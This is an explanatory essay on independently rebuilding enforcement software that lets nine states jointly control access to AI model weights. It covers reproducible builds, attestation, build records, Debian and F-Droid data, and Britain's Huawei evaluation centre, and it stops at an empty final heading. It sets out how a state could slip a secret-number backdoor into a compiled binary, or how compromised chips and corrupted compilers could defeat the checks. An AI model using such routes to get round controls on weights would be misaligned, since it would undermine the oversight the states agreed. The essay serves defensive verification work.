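# How several states can each rebuild shared AI enforcement software, and what to do when a rebuild does not match

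## What a national rebuild proves and what it leaves unproved

Independent rebuilding checks whether a program in use comes from the source code that people have read. Someone other than the supplier compiles the same code and compares the result with the program the supplier delivered. Open-source projects use this method so that nobody has to rely on a distributor's claim about what a download contains.

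Governments could need it for a similar reason. Under some proposed AI agreements, rival states would jointly control the weights of powerful models or the computing power they depend on. Weights are the numbers a model acquires in training, and anyone with enough hardware can copy and run them. Enforcement software would carry out the states' joint decisions by allowing or blocking access to the weights and computing power. A state that secretly altered this software could overrule the others.

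Suppose that nine states share a data centre that stores the encrypted weights of an AI model. The enforcement software unlocks the weights only when at least six of the nine governments have sent a signed approval. The numbers are arbitrary, but *Verification for International AI Governance*, by Harack, Trager and colleagues, proposes a similar neutral data centre. Rival states would inspect and monitor it together, preferably in a state without close ties to either side, and in normal operation nothing would go in or out unless both sides agreed. None of the nine states would want to rely on enforcement software that a rival had compiled.

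### From source code to a running machine

Programmers write source code, which is text that a trained person can read. The enforcement software's source code includes a line like "if the number of valid approvals is at least six, release the key". A processor cannot execute that text, so a program called a compiler translates it into a binary, a long string of ones and zeros that holds instructions for the processor. The compiler discards most of what helps a human reader, and the six may remain only as the value of one byte among millions. Changing that byte to a one would let a single government release the weights. Specialists can work backwards from a binary to something readable, but the work is slow and a small change is easy to miss. The binary that matters here is the deployed binary, the one running on the shared machines.

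Comparing the hashes of two binaries is enough to tell whether the binaries match. A hash is a short fingerprint of a file, commonly 64 characters long, that changes if any bit of the file changes. With a sound hash function, nobody knows a practical way to make two different files with the same hash.

A state also has to learn the hash of a program running in a distant building. It can do this through remote attestation, in which a chip signs a statement giving the hash of the software loaded on it. *They don't care about this* (Wilde, Gutfleisch and colleagues, 2026) describes how this works in trusted execution environments, which are protected areas of a processor that shield a program even from the machine's operator. The chip's built-in software hashes the code and data present when the protected program starts, then signs the hash with a private key specific to that hardware. The remote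 party checks the signature, for instance through a service that the chip's vendor runs, and compares the hash with a reference value it already trusts.

If that reference value comes from whoever compiled the program, the attestation shows only that the machine runs what they said it would run.

### The chain of evidence

Wilde and colleagues set out a chain of source inspection, rebuilding and attestation. For the nine states it would work like this:

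1. Experts from each state read the agreed source code and satisfy themselves that it counts approvals correctly and offers no way around the count.
2. Each state that acts as a rebuilder compiles this source on its own machines and computes the hash of the result.
3. Each rebuilder obtains an attested hash from the chips in the data centre and compares it with its own.

Let *S* be the agreed source, *C*ᵢ(*S*) the binary that state *i* obtains by compiling it, *B* the deployed binary and *h* the hash function. The chip reports *h*(*B*), and state *i* computes *h*(*C*ᵢ(*S*)). The rebuild is a match if the two hashes are equal and a mismatch otherwise. A match means that, for practical purposes, *B* = *C*ᵢ(*S*), so the machine runs exactly the binary that the state's own tools produced from the source its own experts read, and the state does not have to trust anyone else's compilation.

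The comparison is informative only if the software has a reproducible build, meaning that the same source, tools and instructions always produce the same bits. Otherwise two honest compilations can differ, for example because the compiler wrote the time of day into the file, and their hashes will then differ even if the two binaries behave the same way. Few existing systems meet this condition. Wilde and colleagues could reproduce only 10 of the 115 deployments they examined.

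Without the rebuild, the state that compiles the software could easily cheat. Suppose one of the nine states offers to compile it for everyone. It publishes clean source code, which all nine delegations read and approve. On its own build machine, it adds a few lines that count any request containing a secret number as six approvals. It then compiles the altered version and sends the binary to the data centre, together with the hash. The chips correctly attest that they are running a binary with that hash. The other eight states compare the attested hash with the one they received, see that they match and have no reason to object. Months later, the state that compiled the software sends the secret number and copies out the weights.

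If the eight had rebuilt the software, each would have compiled the clean source and obtained a hash that did not match. They would have known something was wrong before the software went live, but not yet whether the cause was fraud or a mistake in someone's build.

A state that signs a binary it has not rebuilt is vouching for a file whose contents it knows only from the supplier, even if other states must sign it too. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) discusses a proposed device, called flexHEG, that pairs an AI chip with a tamper-resistant processor able to check and restrict what the chip does. In the basic scheme, the device accepts new firmware, the low-level software that runs it, only if every state in a set of approvers has signed it. Each approver can therefore veto new firmware, but the veto does not give it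 independent knowledge of what the firmware contains.

Another way to fill the gap is to compile the software inside protected hardware. Wilde and colleagues cite a scheme called attestable builds, in which a trusted execution environment checks the source, builds it and signs the hash of the result. States could then rely on that signature instead of compiling the software themselves. But they would depend on a chip for both the compilation and the report of what is running, so one compromised chip design could make both unreliable.

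### What a match leaves open

A rebuild that matches still contains every fault in the source. If the reviewers missed a mistake that lets one government's approval count twice, nine faithful rebuilds will all contain it. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) notes that people found more than 1,000 security vulnerabilities in the Linux operating system within a few years, despite decades of scrutiny of its millions of lines of code.

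Enforcement software could be much smaller. Baker and colleagues point to open-source hypervisors, which keep several systems on one machine separate, that have only tens of thousands of lines of code. At that size, it also becomes more realistic to formally verify the code, which means proving mathematically that it meets its specification. The states would still have to agree that the specification itself is right.

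A deliberate backdoor is harder to find than a mistake, because its author has tried to make it look innocent. Aarne and Petrie worry about this even for open-source designs. One of their examples is Dual_EC_DRBG, a public US standard for generating random numbers in which many suspect the National Security Agency planted a weakness. If the nine states generated their approval keys with such code, one of them might be able to work out the others' keys and forge their approvals, and every rebuild would still match. Aarne and Petrie suggest a detailed international review, or joint design from the start, in which somebody has to justify each choice. That makes a planted weakness much harder to defend, though it cannot rule one out.

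The hash may also not cover everything that determines how the software behaves. In the systems that Wilde and colleagues describe, the basic measurement covers the program's *initial* code and data. If the enforcement software reads the number six, or the list of the nine governments' public keys, from a settings file after it starts, somebody could change the rule without changing the hash. These values should therefore be in the part that the chip measures. An attestation also doesn't prove that the same software is still running later. Baker and colleagues list several ways to show that firmware stays in place, including queries at random times that the device must answer quickly and a secure counter that would reveal a swap.

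The more serious worry is the chip. A compromised chip could run the altered binary while reporting the hash of the clean one, and all nine states would record a match. According to Harack and colleagues, the whole mechanism depends on a private key embedded in the hardware, and anyone who extracts that key can forge these reports. The record of such hardware is not reassuring. Baker and colleagues cite a graduate student who used a laptop to break a certified Intel security module in 2020. They also cite Intel's own count of 55 vulnerabilities discovered in 2024 across its and AMD's technologies for protected computing and for anchoring trust in hardware.

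Inspecting the chips is also difficult. Harack and colleagues know of no method for imaging an advanced chip without destroying it, or for proving that two chips are identical, so inspecting a sample does not show that the other chips are sound. They also warn that unrestricted physical access by a capable state undermines every form of hardware governance. In the nine-state data centre, the value of a match therefore depends a good deal on who guards the building and who made and delivered the chips.

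Finally, the rebuilders may share a corrupted tool. A corrupted compiler can insert hidden code into a binary even when the source code is clean, and if all nine states use copies of that compiler, all nine will get the same hash as the deployed binary.

### Shared software in proposals for AI agreements

Researchers working on verification for AI agreements mostly look to joint inspection or joint authorship to produce software that rivals could both accept. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) calls for the flexHEG system to be open source and auditable, requires that third parties can verify its integrity, and would allow updates only if enough stakeholders named in advance authorise them. Aarne and Petrie add that software and firmware are easier to check after the fact than physical defences. Existing code might therefore be acceptable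 after an international review, though very suspicious states could insist on rewriting it together.

Harack and colleagues argue that parts of the verification software must be developed jointly or openly. They cite as precedent the American and Soviet technical teams that built nuclear verification tools together during the Cold War. They would also offer cash rewards for finding flaws and have both sides review code before it runs inside protected hardware. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) also suggest that trusted execution environments could admit only code that both sides have approved, but they doubt that existing AI chips are secure enough against well-resourced states.

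Baker and colleagues come closest to providing the missing link. They list a "secure compiler" and secure boot (a chip feature that lets only approved system software start) among the ways to confirm that disclosed software is authentic, but they don't explain how to use a secure compiler. If nobody trusts the hardware designer's reference hashes, they suggest that the two sides create their own by emulating a compliant start-up inside protected hardware. Both sides would then have an agreed value to compare against, but it would be tied to a start-up they had arranged together, not to source code that both had read.

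They even consider something like a rebuild for the chips, by rerunning the programs that turn a written hardware description into a physical layout. This is difficult because the programs may not give the same result twice, and processing a modern chip design can use 20,000 to 100,000 processor cores.

In *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a working paper for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Cankaya treats software as untrusted, however closely a state has inspected it, unless that state made it at home or can formally verify it. A national rebuild would not meet this standard, because others helped write the program that the state compiles at home. Cankaya proposes running the same inputs through at least three separately sourced systems, with different hardware and software, and comparing their outputs. If the outputs differ, nothing leaves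 the facility and an investigation begins.

Under this approach, the nine states would use several independently written approval counters instead of one shared program. This suits a decision as simple as "release" or "do not release" and, unlike rebuilding, protects against a backdoor in any single program. But the states would have to write and maintain several sound programs that agree on every odd case, such as an approval that arrives just as its deadline passes, or legitimate releases would stall. They would also still need to trust whatever compares the programs' answers. Aarne and Petrie run into the same problem with duplicate processors from rival blocs, where the part that compares them must sit in an enclosure that everyone trusts. To address this problem, Cankaya proposes routing the signals through simple optical parts that both sides can inspect, under constant physical monitoring.

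The two approaches can be combined, since states that rely on one of the separate programs could still rebuild it themselves. But where these works discuss shared software, they do not specify which states compile it, with which tools, how many must report a match before a binary is deployed, or who decides what happens when the hashes differ. Any rebuild procedure for nine states is therefore an inference from other fields, chiefly open-source software, trusted hardware and Britain's attempt to rebuild the code in Huawei's telecoms equipment.

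## Making a build that every state can repeat exactly

If nine states compiled the same source code on nine ordinary computers, they would probably get several different hashes, even if nobody had cheated. This is because the clock, the name of the working folder, the order in which the disk lists its files and the versions of other programs on the machine can all affect the binary.

Open-source developers have worked on this problem for more than a decade, most visibly in Debian, a free operating system made of tens of thousands of separately built packages. According to *reproduce.debian.net* (Levsen, 2026), whoever publishes the software decides which features of the build environment a rebuilder has to copy. For enforcement software, the nine states would have to agree on that list and each copy every feature on it, and nothing outside the list may affect the output.

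### Why honest builds differ

Levsen lists timestamps six times before naming any other cause of differences between builds. In the C language, for instance, a programmer can write a placeholder that the compiler replaces with the current date. *Understanding Build Reproducibility in the F-Droid Ecosystem* (Nanni, Malka and colleagues, 2026) shows two builds of a Bible app that differ because each contains the date and time it was compiled. The usual fix is a setting called SOURCE_DATE_EPOCH, which gives build tools a fixed time to use instead of the current time. The time zone also needs to be the same for every build. In July, Reproducible Builds (2026), the project that coordinates much of this work, added the font editor FontForge to its catalogue of known problems because its output varies by time zone.

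Compilers often record the full path of each source file, so building the same code in different folders can produce different output. The states can all build at the same path, or use a compiler option that replaces the real path with an agreed one. Wilde and colleagues compiled Microsoft's Confidential Consortium Framework, a system for running applications on protected hardware, but could not match the official hash until the developers told them which folder Microsoft's build system used.

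Disks also list the files in a folder in different orders, and a tool that processes files in the order listed will produce different binaries. Sorting the list first fixes this. Developers can check for the fault with disorderfs, a tool that scrambles the order. Archive files, which bundle many files into one, can also make builds differ because they store each file's owner and modification time. The build has to set these to constant values.

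Some compilers generate random identifiers, and some programs add random bytes during the build. In April, Reproducible Builds (2026) reported that certain programs written in Rust embed a random "secret" during compilation to resist attacks that would slow them down. One of the project's developers pointed out that this secret is public anyway when everybody downloads the same binary. A build should use a fixed seed, and the program should wait until it is running to generate any number that has to be unpredictable. Occasionally the randomness comes from a program that reads memory before writing to it and picks up whatever was there, which is a bug that somebody has to fix.

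Large builds save time by running many steps at once, sometimes on several machines. A developer told Wilde and colleagues that the final binary may then depend on how the machines divided the work. Build tools can avoid this by combining the results in a fixed order. If a tool cannot do that, the states could run the steps one at a time. The extra time should be acceptable for a program as small as an approval counter.

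The last common cause is an unpinned dependency. Programs rely on libraries and tools written by others, and a build that does not specify exact versions will fetch whatever is current. Solarin, Kalu and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducibility is Not Enough*, rebuilt a Python package called tidesurf, whose developers had used version 3.2.3 of a tool that generates C code. The rebuild fetched version 3.2.6 and produced different code. Pinning each dependency by its hash is safer than pinning only its version number, because somebody could replace the file behind a version number.

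### What the build record must hold

Debian records the environment of each build in a file with the ending .buildinfo, which rebuilders use to recreate that environment. No published scheme sets out an equivalent for rival states. Judging by Debian's practice and by the failures that Wilde and Solarin and their colleagues document, the nine states' build record would need at least:

- the exact source revision and its hash, including code from other repositories and any changes that release scripts make before compilation
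- the version and hash of every compiler, linker, library and other tool, including the libraries that those libraries need
- an image of the build machine's operating system, and the type of processor
- every command in order, with its compiler options, environment variables, language and time zone
- the working folder, the fixed timestamp, any random seeds and, where it affects the output, the number of parallel steps
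- the files that the build should produce, the exact part of them that the chip will measure, and the tool and command that compute this measurement

The first item is easy to get wrong. Solarin and colleagues found projects whose release scripts edit the source, save the result as a new revision and publish the package from that revision. The official record can still point to the earlier revision. A state that rebuilt the earlier revision would get a mismatch and might suspect fraud.

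The last item matters because attestation does not always give a single hash. Intel's TDX, which protects a whole virtual machine, reports five measured values. Wilde and colleagues rebuilt the TDX version of Secret Network, a blockchain platform, and matched two of the five. They thought incomplete instructions for the measuring tool were an unlikely explanation, because they had run the same command on the official files and their own. The developers did not reply. States in that position would have to argue over whether two matches were enough, so they should agree beforehand which values must match and how to compute them.

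### Keys, signatures and certificates

A build cannot include a secret that only one party knows, because nobody else can put the same secret into their copy. Secret Network's developers, for example, sign the production build of its older version, for Intel's SGX technology, with a key they do not disclose, and Wilde and colleagues classify that version as unreproducible by design. The nine states could make the rebuild work by sharing such a secret among themselves, but then any of them could use it.

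A certificate can prevent an exact rebuild even when it contains nothing secret. Wilde and colleagues describe protected versions of two common server programs, NGINX and MongoDB, whose build scripts create a new certificate each time. The chip's hash covers the certificate, so even the developers would get a different hash if they ran their own build again. It is better to supply the certificate after the program has started and passed attestation. The nine states could handle private keys the same way. The chip would first attest to a binary without secrets, and the states would compare hashes before sending in keys or letting the software generate its own inside the protected area.

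Signatures also have to stay outside the binary, because a government shows its approval by signing the binary's hash, and adding the signature to the binary would change that hash. Android avoids the problem by having developers sign the hash of the unsigned app and attach the signature afterwards. The nine governments could keep their signatures in separate files.

Removing keys can make software less convenient. Arch Linux, another free operating system, now offers a reproducible system image, but Reproducible Builds notes that Arch's developers had to remove the keys from the program that installs software. That program does not work until the user sets up new keys.

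The nine governments' public keys are the exception and should stay inside the hashed part. They are not secret, and they cause no mismatch because they are the same in every build.

### Trusted hardware and Debian

The fixes are well known, but developers of software for trusted hardware rarely apply them. Wilde and colleagues drew their sample from a public list of open-source SGX projects and from Microsoft's and Google's online marketplaces. They kept the 115 deployments that were active, ran on protected hardware, and could be obtained without negotiating with a vendor.

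To test a deployment, the researchers needed its source code and something to compare their build with, either a published hash or an official binary. Only 27 deployments offered both. Another 59 published source code with no reference, 7 had a reference but no source, and 22 had neither. Following each of the 27 projects' own instructions, they compiled 25. The other two needed components that were no longer available. Ten builds gave the right hash, three of them only after the developers supplied information that was not public.

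All 10 were among the 84 non-academic projects, where the choice of build system made a visible difference:

| Main build system | Projects | Reproduced | Share |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Bazel, Nix or Yocto | 7 | 3 | 42.9% |
| Ready-made Docker image | 9 | 2 | 22.2% |
| Docker recipe | 11 | 2 | 18.2% |
| Not specified | 57 | 3 | 5.3% |

Bazel, Nix and Yocto make developers specify the versions of what goes into a build. Docker packages a program and the files it needs into an image, but a Docker recipe can still specify the latest version of everything. In a study that Reproducible Builds (2026) summarised in February, Solarin tested 2,000 software repositories with Docker recipes, and just over half produced a working image. Without changes to the build set-up, only 2.7% of those images were identical when rebuilt.

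The differences in the table are statistically significant (*p* = 0.012), but three successes out of seven is little evidence for choosing a tool. Developers who already care about reproducibility may also be more likely to pick Nix.

When Wilde and colleagues could find out why a rebuild had failed, the cause was often poor records. The instructions for Gramine, a system for running ordinary programs in protected hardware, specified one operating system, but the developers had built the official release on another. The developers of Ternoa, a blockchain project, no longer knew all the components in their release. The researchers never learned the cause for 11 of the 17 projects that remained unreproducible, because the developers did not respond. Britain had similar difficulties when it tried to rebuild Huawei's software.

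The researchers also interviewed 12 SGX developers, and only one described reproducibility as a priority. Another said that companies know about the problem but "don't care about this". The cost does not seem prohibitive. One team assigned a full-time employee, who spent five or six weeks making the build repeatable. The developer who prioritized reproducibility put the cost at perhaps 5% to 10% of the development budget over the years.

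Reproducible builds are possible on newer hardware that protects an entire virtual machine, although one interviewee thought them practically impossible there because the hash covers a whole operating system. Wilde and colleagues reproduced 4 of the 14 non-academic projects that used AMD's version of this technology, compared with 6 of the 65 that used SGX, which protects a single program. These numbers are too small to show that the newer hardware is easier to work with.

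Debian's developers made reproducibility a common goal, and most of its packages can now be reproduced. Its first mass rebuild, in September 2013, reproduced 24% of packages, according to *reproducible builds in language package managers* (2026). On 9 May 2026, Levsen reported that 97.2% of packages in the coming release were reproducible on amd64, the processor type in most PCs and servers, with 512 source packages still failing. The 97.2% figure comes from a service that takes each package Debian distributes and tries to rebuild it from its .buildinfo file.

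That same weekend, Debian made the goal a rule. Gevers (2026) announced in *bits from the release team* that the software which admits packages to the next release would now block new packages that fail to reproduce and existing packages that have stopped reproducing. But packages that have never been reproducible can stay for now, maintainers can ask for exceptions, and the release team can ignore results for particular processor types.

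Levsen calls reaching 100% reproducibility a political decision rather than a technical one. The record of SUSE, which sells a version of Linux to businesses, supports this view. According to Reproducible Builds (2025), SUSE made reproducible builds an official goal for its main server product, and by July 2025 only 16 of the product's 3,319 source packages still had significant problems, and 7 of those had fixes on the way.

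The nine states would have to reproduce only one modest program and its dependencies, and could refuse to deploy it until they succeeded. They should expect urgent repairs to be harder. Debian's reproducibility rate for security updates to its current stable release was only 82.7% on amd64, though only 15 source packages failed. If some states could not reproduce a rushed repair, all nine would have to choose between running software with a known flaw and running a binary they have not verified.

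Debian also runs a stress test that varies the build conditions. An undated results page from Reproducible Builds gives a pass rate of 95.4% for the coming release on amd64. Gevers argues that users care more about whether anyone can reproduce the binaries they run. The nine states could stress-test each new version before adopting it, then rebuild the exact version they deploy.

### How builds decay

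A build that all nine states can repeat today may fail in five years, when a dispute leads one of them to check an old version. Nanni and colleagues measured this kind of decay in F-Droid, an app store that compiles open-source Android apps from source. They tried to rebuild 18,904 app versions, published between 2018 and 2026, that F-Droid had already confirmed as reproducible.

The researchers rebuilt 15,831 app versions, about 84% of the sample. Of these, 94% were identical to the originals, so roughly 79% of the sample passed. Older versions were more likely to fail to build, and the researchers could test only around half of those that were about five years old. Missing dependencies caused 76% of the failed builds, and in another 10% the app's own source code had disappeared.

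To get these results, the researchers had to infer from each app's publication date which of four operating system versions F-Droid had used, because F-Droid had not kept a systematic record of its build environments. A rebuilder who used the current tools would probably have done worse.

Decay is much slower where a system preserves its inputs. Malka, Zacchiroli and Zimmermann studied a decade of Nix packages and found that nearly all the old ones could still be built, according to a June summary by Reproducible Builds (2026). The share of rebuilt packages that were identical to the originals was much lower in the early years, but reached 93% in 2024. Keeping the inputs makes a rebuild possible, but developers still have to remove timestamps and other sources of variation to make it identical.

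### What missing build records cost

Solarin and colleagues studied software whose build records were incomplete from the start. They sampled 34,005 packages from four large public collections for Rust, JavaScript, Python and Ruby, where developers usually compile their own packages and upload the result. The researchers' automated system had to work out the source revision, tools and commands from public information alone.

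It completed a rebuild for 83% of the Rust packages but only 62% of the JavaScript ones. The share of all sampled packages that it verified ranged from 25% to 80%. The verified packages include some that differed only in details such as file dates or documentation, which the nine states would have to treat as mismatches. Exact matches can be much rarer. In a study of popular Python packages, which Reproducible Builds summarised in July, Dietrich and colleagues found that two automated rebuilding tools produced identical files in only 15.4% and 19.1% of cases.

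When Solarin and colleagues built each package in their study twice, the two results were identical at least 93% of the time in every collection. Both builds ran on the same server with the same tools, which is a far easier test than nine governments would face. Still, the result suggests that many mismatches with the original arose because nobody could tell exactly how the author had made it.

A closer look at 134 packages that were not identical supports this. The researchers identified 185 causes, including 47 differences in tool or library versions, 38 changes that automated release scripts had made to the source, and 28 extra files that such scripts had generated. Only 18 were unfixed timestamps.

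Some packages come with a signed statement of which source revision and release script produced them. Using these statements as build records added at most 3.6 percentage points to the share of packages that the researchers could verify. Packages with statements did much better than others even when the researchers ignored the statements, so most of the advantage probably came from their developers' more careful habits. Rerunning the original release scripts improved only 5 of 210 results. It turned one mismatch into an exact match, which depended on the script specifying the right compiler version.

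Packages that contain code compiled for a particular processor were harder to verify, and the enforcement software would probably contain such code. Debian's 97.2% rate on amd64 suggests that such packages can be verified if the build record is complete.

### An archive in every state

The states therefore need to keep the inputs as well as the list of them. Nanni and colleagues recommend storing an app's source and all its dependencies in a long-term public archive, and having the build fetch them from there if the original sites fail. If rival states relied on a single archive, whoever ran it could stop the others from rebuilding by withdrawing one obscure library, and could claim it was a technical fault.

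Each of the nine should instead hold a full copy on its own territory, containing the build record, every file named in it, the compilers, and the image of the build machine's operating system. This is a reason to choose open-source tools, because the licence for a commercial compiler might forbid copying or might expire.

Small projects already do some of this. IzzyOnDroid, another collection of Android apps, now keeps its own copies of frequently used build tools because GitHub, which hosts much of the world's open-source code, was not always available. Bastin and Galowicz, whose paper the Reproducible Builds project summarised in June, build a security product called DevGuard both on GitHub's commercial service and on a German government platform, then compare the hashes. This is close to a national rebuild, although one project controls both builds.

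A state can test its archive by disconnecting a clean machine from the internet and building the enforcement software from the stored files alone. It should do this before approving a new version, and again every year or so for as long as anyone might dispute that version. If the build stops because a file is missing, the state can still get a copy from one of the other eight states and check it against the hash in the build record.

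## Britain's attempt to rebuild Huawei's software

Britain spent about ten years trying to link the source code of Huawei, the Chinese telecoms company, to the binaries in British networks. Huawei became prominent in Britain in 2004, when it won work on a major upgrade of BT's network. This is the best-documented attempt of its kind by a state, because the board that oversaw the work published a report almost every year.

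### Who ran the evaluation centre

Huawei opened the Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) in Banbury, Oxfordshire, in November 2010 under an agreement with the British government. According to the HCSEC Oversight Board's *1st Annual Report 2015* (2015), Huawei owned, ran and paid for the centre, but the centre's first obligation was to GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency. Its staff were UK nationals who needed the same security clearance as intelligence officers, and its managing director had worked at GCHQ for 40 years. The centre had 25 staff in 2014 and 39 at the end of 2020.

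Huawei therefore employed the people who were checking it. In 2013 a parliamentary committee recommended that GCHQ employ them instead, or at least that the government strengthen its oversight of them. The government chose stronger oversight. The UK Government's *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre* (2013), a review by the National Security Adviser, argued that Huawei employees would have fuller access to the company's code and engineers. Huawei also had non-disclosure agreements with hundreds of suppliers, which would have made it harder to show the suppliers' code to outsiders.

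The Oversight Board began work in 2014. A senior GCHQ official chaired it and a Huawei executive was deputy chair. Other members came from government departments, Huawei, BT and Vodafone. The board worked by consensus, but GCHQ could make the final decision if members disagreed. Each year the accountants Ernst & Young audited the centre's independence from Huawei's headquarters and repeatedly found no major concerns, but they did find lapses. According to the HCSEC Oversight Board's *Annual Report 2020* (2020), the centre released three reports to Huawei before formally disclosing them to the British side, though all three concerned low-impact issues.

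### What "binary equivalence" meant

The centre's analysts searched Huawei's products for vulnerabilities, partly by reading source code. This reading was of limited use unless the software in British networks had been built from the same source. The test for this was "binary equivalence". The HCSEC Oversight Board's *Annual Report 2019* (2019) defines it as the ability to build a product at the centre and produce a binary that is equivalent, but not necessarily identical, to the one Huawei's developers in China had released. The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the part of GCHQ that had taken over this work, expected any differences to be easy to explain.

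Equivalence is a looser standard than the identical hashes the nine states would require, because somebody has to judge whether the remaining differences are harmless. The HCSEC Oversight Board regarded equivalence as an interim step that Huawei's extremely complex build process made necessary.

### The first attempt and the four pilot products

The centre first tried to demonstrate equivalence in 2011 but could not because it lacked some of the source code; Huawei's delivery team had been extracting only the code for features that British operators had bought. Huawei did not commit to providing the full code and build environments until December 2016. The board still concluded in 2015 that the centre had met its obligation to provide assurance that any risks to national security were "sufficiently mitigated". It reached the same conclusion in its *Annual Report 2016* (2016) and in *Huawei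 cyber security evaluation centre* (2017).

Huawei finished redelivering its source code in 2017, three months early. Every new package contained more code than the one it replaced, so the analysts had been working from incomplete source code for years.

Besides the incomplete source, the HCSEC Oversight Board had reported in 2017 that Huawei's own developers could not get a consistent binary when they built a product repeatedly. The board's *Annual Report 2018* (2018) describes how the NCSC and the centre asked Huawei to analyse four products from different parts of the company. All four had the same underlying faults. After considerable work by both sides, one could be built repeatedly to match the version that Huawei distributed. The board expected the other three to follow in the first half of 2018, and every remaining product by the middle of 2020. Until then, it could give only "limited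 assurance", because nobody could trace the code that the centre examined through to the programs that operators used.

The schedule soon slipped. By March 2019, eight years after the centre opened, it had a repeatable build of only one product, a broadband head end, which sits at the operator's end of customers' broadband lines. The board reported that no British operator could deploy this version, because it depended on versions of other software that the operators' networks could not accommodate. Huawei had delivered binaries for the other three pilots, two from its mobile network product lines and one for optical transmission. The centre had not finished validating them, and had postponed the optical product to 2019.

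### What was wrong with the builds

The board asked the centre to find out why the builds kept failing. The centre traced each failure to the way Huawei built its software.

Huawei compiled its products on virtual machines, which are simulated computers that an engineer can set up afresh for each build. Many of Huawei's still contained source code and output from earlier builds when a new build started. A build on such a machine may use an unrecorded leftover file, and a rebuild on a clean machine will then produce a different result.

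Huawei had also installed some compilers and other tools several times in the same environment, and many of the tools were well past the end of their makers' support. Some were non-deterministic, and some optimised code differently depending on settings in the machine's environment. The centre could not easily recreate many of these environments.

Version control was just as weak. Components with apparently identical version numbers differed significantly, and some product upgrades replaced components with older versions. In one release of Huawei's 4G base station software, the centre found 70 complete copies of OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, in four versions, and 304 partial copies. A later release had only six complete copies, but it still appeared to contain code with ten publicly known vulnerabilities, some dating back to 2006.

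Even the source code could be misleading. Huawei's rules required developers to use safe versions of certain functions that copy data in memory. In places, developers had redefined the safe function's name so that it called the unsafe one. An analyst who saw the safe name could not tell what the compiler would produce without finding the redefinition elsewhere. The NCSC thought some developers might be hiding bad practice instead of fixing it.

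The NCSC nevertheless attributed the defects to poor engineering and did not believe that Chinese state interference had caused them. Much of the evidence supports this. The faults appeared across product lines, and British officials had been asking Huawei to improve its version control since 2010. But this judgement covered only the defects the centre had found. As long as the centre could not match the binaries to their source code, it could not rule out that somebody had altered a product during compilation. A disorderly build process would help a saboteur, because it offers an innocent explanation for almost any difference.

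### How Britain responded

By 2019 the NCSC and the centre doubted that the equivalence programme was worth continuing in its existing form. They agreed that it would be better to redesign Huawei's build process from scratch so that it routinely produced repeatable builds. The NCSC advised the board that it could offer only limited assurance until the process had fundamentally changed.

Huawei accepted the criticism and promised to spend $2 billion over five years improving its software engineering. The NCSC described this as a proposed budget for activities that Huawei had not yet specified. The board asked for a plan to fix just one product, the 4G base station, and the NCSC and the operators found Huawei's plan unacceptable. Huawei had another four weeks to improve it but made no substantive progress.

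The equipment stayed in service throughout. The NCSC argued that even limited assurance was possible only because the centre's work had given Britain a fairly good understanding of the defects. In an extreme case, the NCSC could direct Huawei on how to fix the equipment already installed. Operators also restricted who could communicate with the equipment, which made its flaws harder to exploit.

Replacing the equipment quickly would have been difficult. A separate problem with an ageing operating system affected a very large number of circuit boards around the country. Operators and Huawei had updated or replaced only 17% of them by the end of 2019 and dealt with another 35% during 2020, according to the HCSEC Oversight Board's *Annual Report 2021* (2021).

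In its 2020 report, which covers work done in 2019, the board announced that the centre had finally verified equivalence for eight product builds. This gave confidence that the centre had inspected the specific products in use. But each build was still a special project for Britain, and the NCSC doubted that Huawei would continue them. Huawei also supplied five versions of its 5G base station to four British operators, so the centre had to analyse different code for each operator.

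The board's 2021 report also says that eight product builds met the standard during 2020, but does not make clear whether these were the same eight. Huawei had by then committed to equivalence for every officially released version of the network products it sold in Britain from December 2020. The board found that the quality of Huawei's software had not improved overall that year. An incident in 2019 had already shown that security could be poor even as rebuilding progressed. While fixing critical vulnerabilities in its broadband equipment, Huawei added a command that switched off other layers of protection.

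Britain changed its purchasing policy in 2020 because of American trade restrictions, not because of missing equivalence. In May, the United States tightened its restrictions on foreign products made with American technology. Huawei had already started replacing American components, and the centre expected the new hardware to be harder to examine. The NCSC feared that the latest rules would prevent it and the centre from giving sufficient assurance for some products. In July it advised operators to stop buying those products, and the government announced that operators would have to remove Huawei equipment from Britain's 5G networks by 2027. The Oversight Board had no part in these decisions.

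### What carries over to the nine states

Britain was a single buyer dealing with a single supplier, which controlled the source code and the tools and employed the engineers who understood them. When a rebuild failed, Britain usually needed Huawei's help to find out why, and its networks already depended on the equipment. The nine states would be in a much stronger position if they owned the source code jointly, kept the tools on their own territory and refused to deploy anything they could not rebuild. Their program would also be far smaller than a base station's software, and they could exclude components covered by another company's non-disclosure agreement.

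Some of Huawei's problems could still recur. Making the first release reproducible would be of little use if the next security update came from a build that could not be reproduced. The states should therefore produce every release, including urgent repairs, with the same repeatable process. They should also run one version everywhere, because a separate version for each site would multiply the work, as happened with Huawei's base stations. Before they approve a rebuilt version, they should test that it works in the data centre, or they could repeat Britain's experience with the broadband head end.

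The British case offers little evidence about how several rebuilders would work together. Britain had only one evaluation centre, so a difference between its binary and Huawei's did not show which side had made the mistake. A second British laboratory could have helped, though perhaps not against every attack. Huawei had agreed to supply its build environments along with the code, and if one of those contained a corrupted compiler, any laboratory that used it would have built the same hidden code into its binary.

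The nine states also could not copy the board's way of settling disagreements. GCHQ had the final say over Huawei on the board, but none of the nine would accept another state in that role. However, the board's members, including Huawei's executives, unanimously approved even its most critical reports and published their full analysis without a confidential annex. This suggests that people with opposing interests can sign a common account of technical faults. But Huawei had customers in Britain to keep, and a government accused of tampering with enforcement software might be less willing to sign.

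"Limited assurance" would also be harder for the nine to accept. Operators could contain most of the flaws in Huawei's equipment by controlling access to it while they waited for repairs. But if a hidden command in the enforcement software released the model's weights even once, whoever received them could keep a copy permanently.

The US trade restrictions imposed on Huawei in 2019 also applied to the centre, because it belonged to Huawei's British subsidiary, and they delayed or blocked some purchases and transfers of testing tools and equipment. In November 2020, Huawei and the NCSC moved the centre into a new company, still owned by Huawei, that was not on the American list. A national rebuilder could face the same difficulty if another government, whether or not it was one of the nine, restricted exports of the computers or software it used. Each state would therefore need to buy spare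 build machines and archive the tools before any dispute began.

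## How many rebuilders are needed

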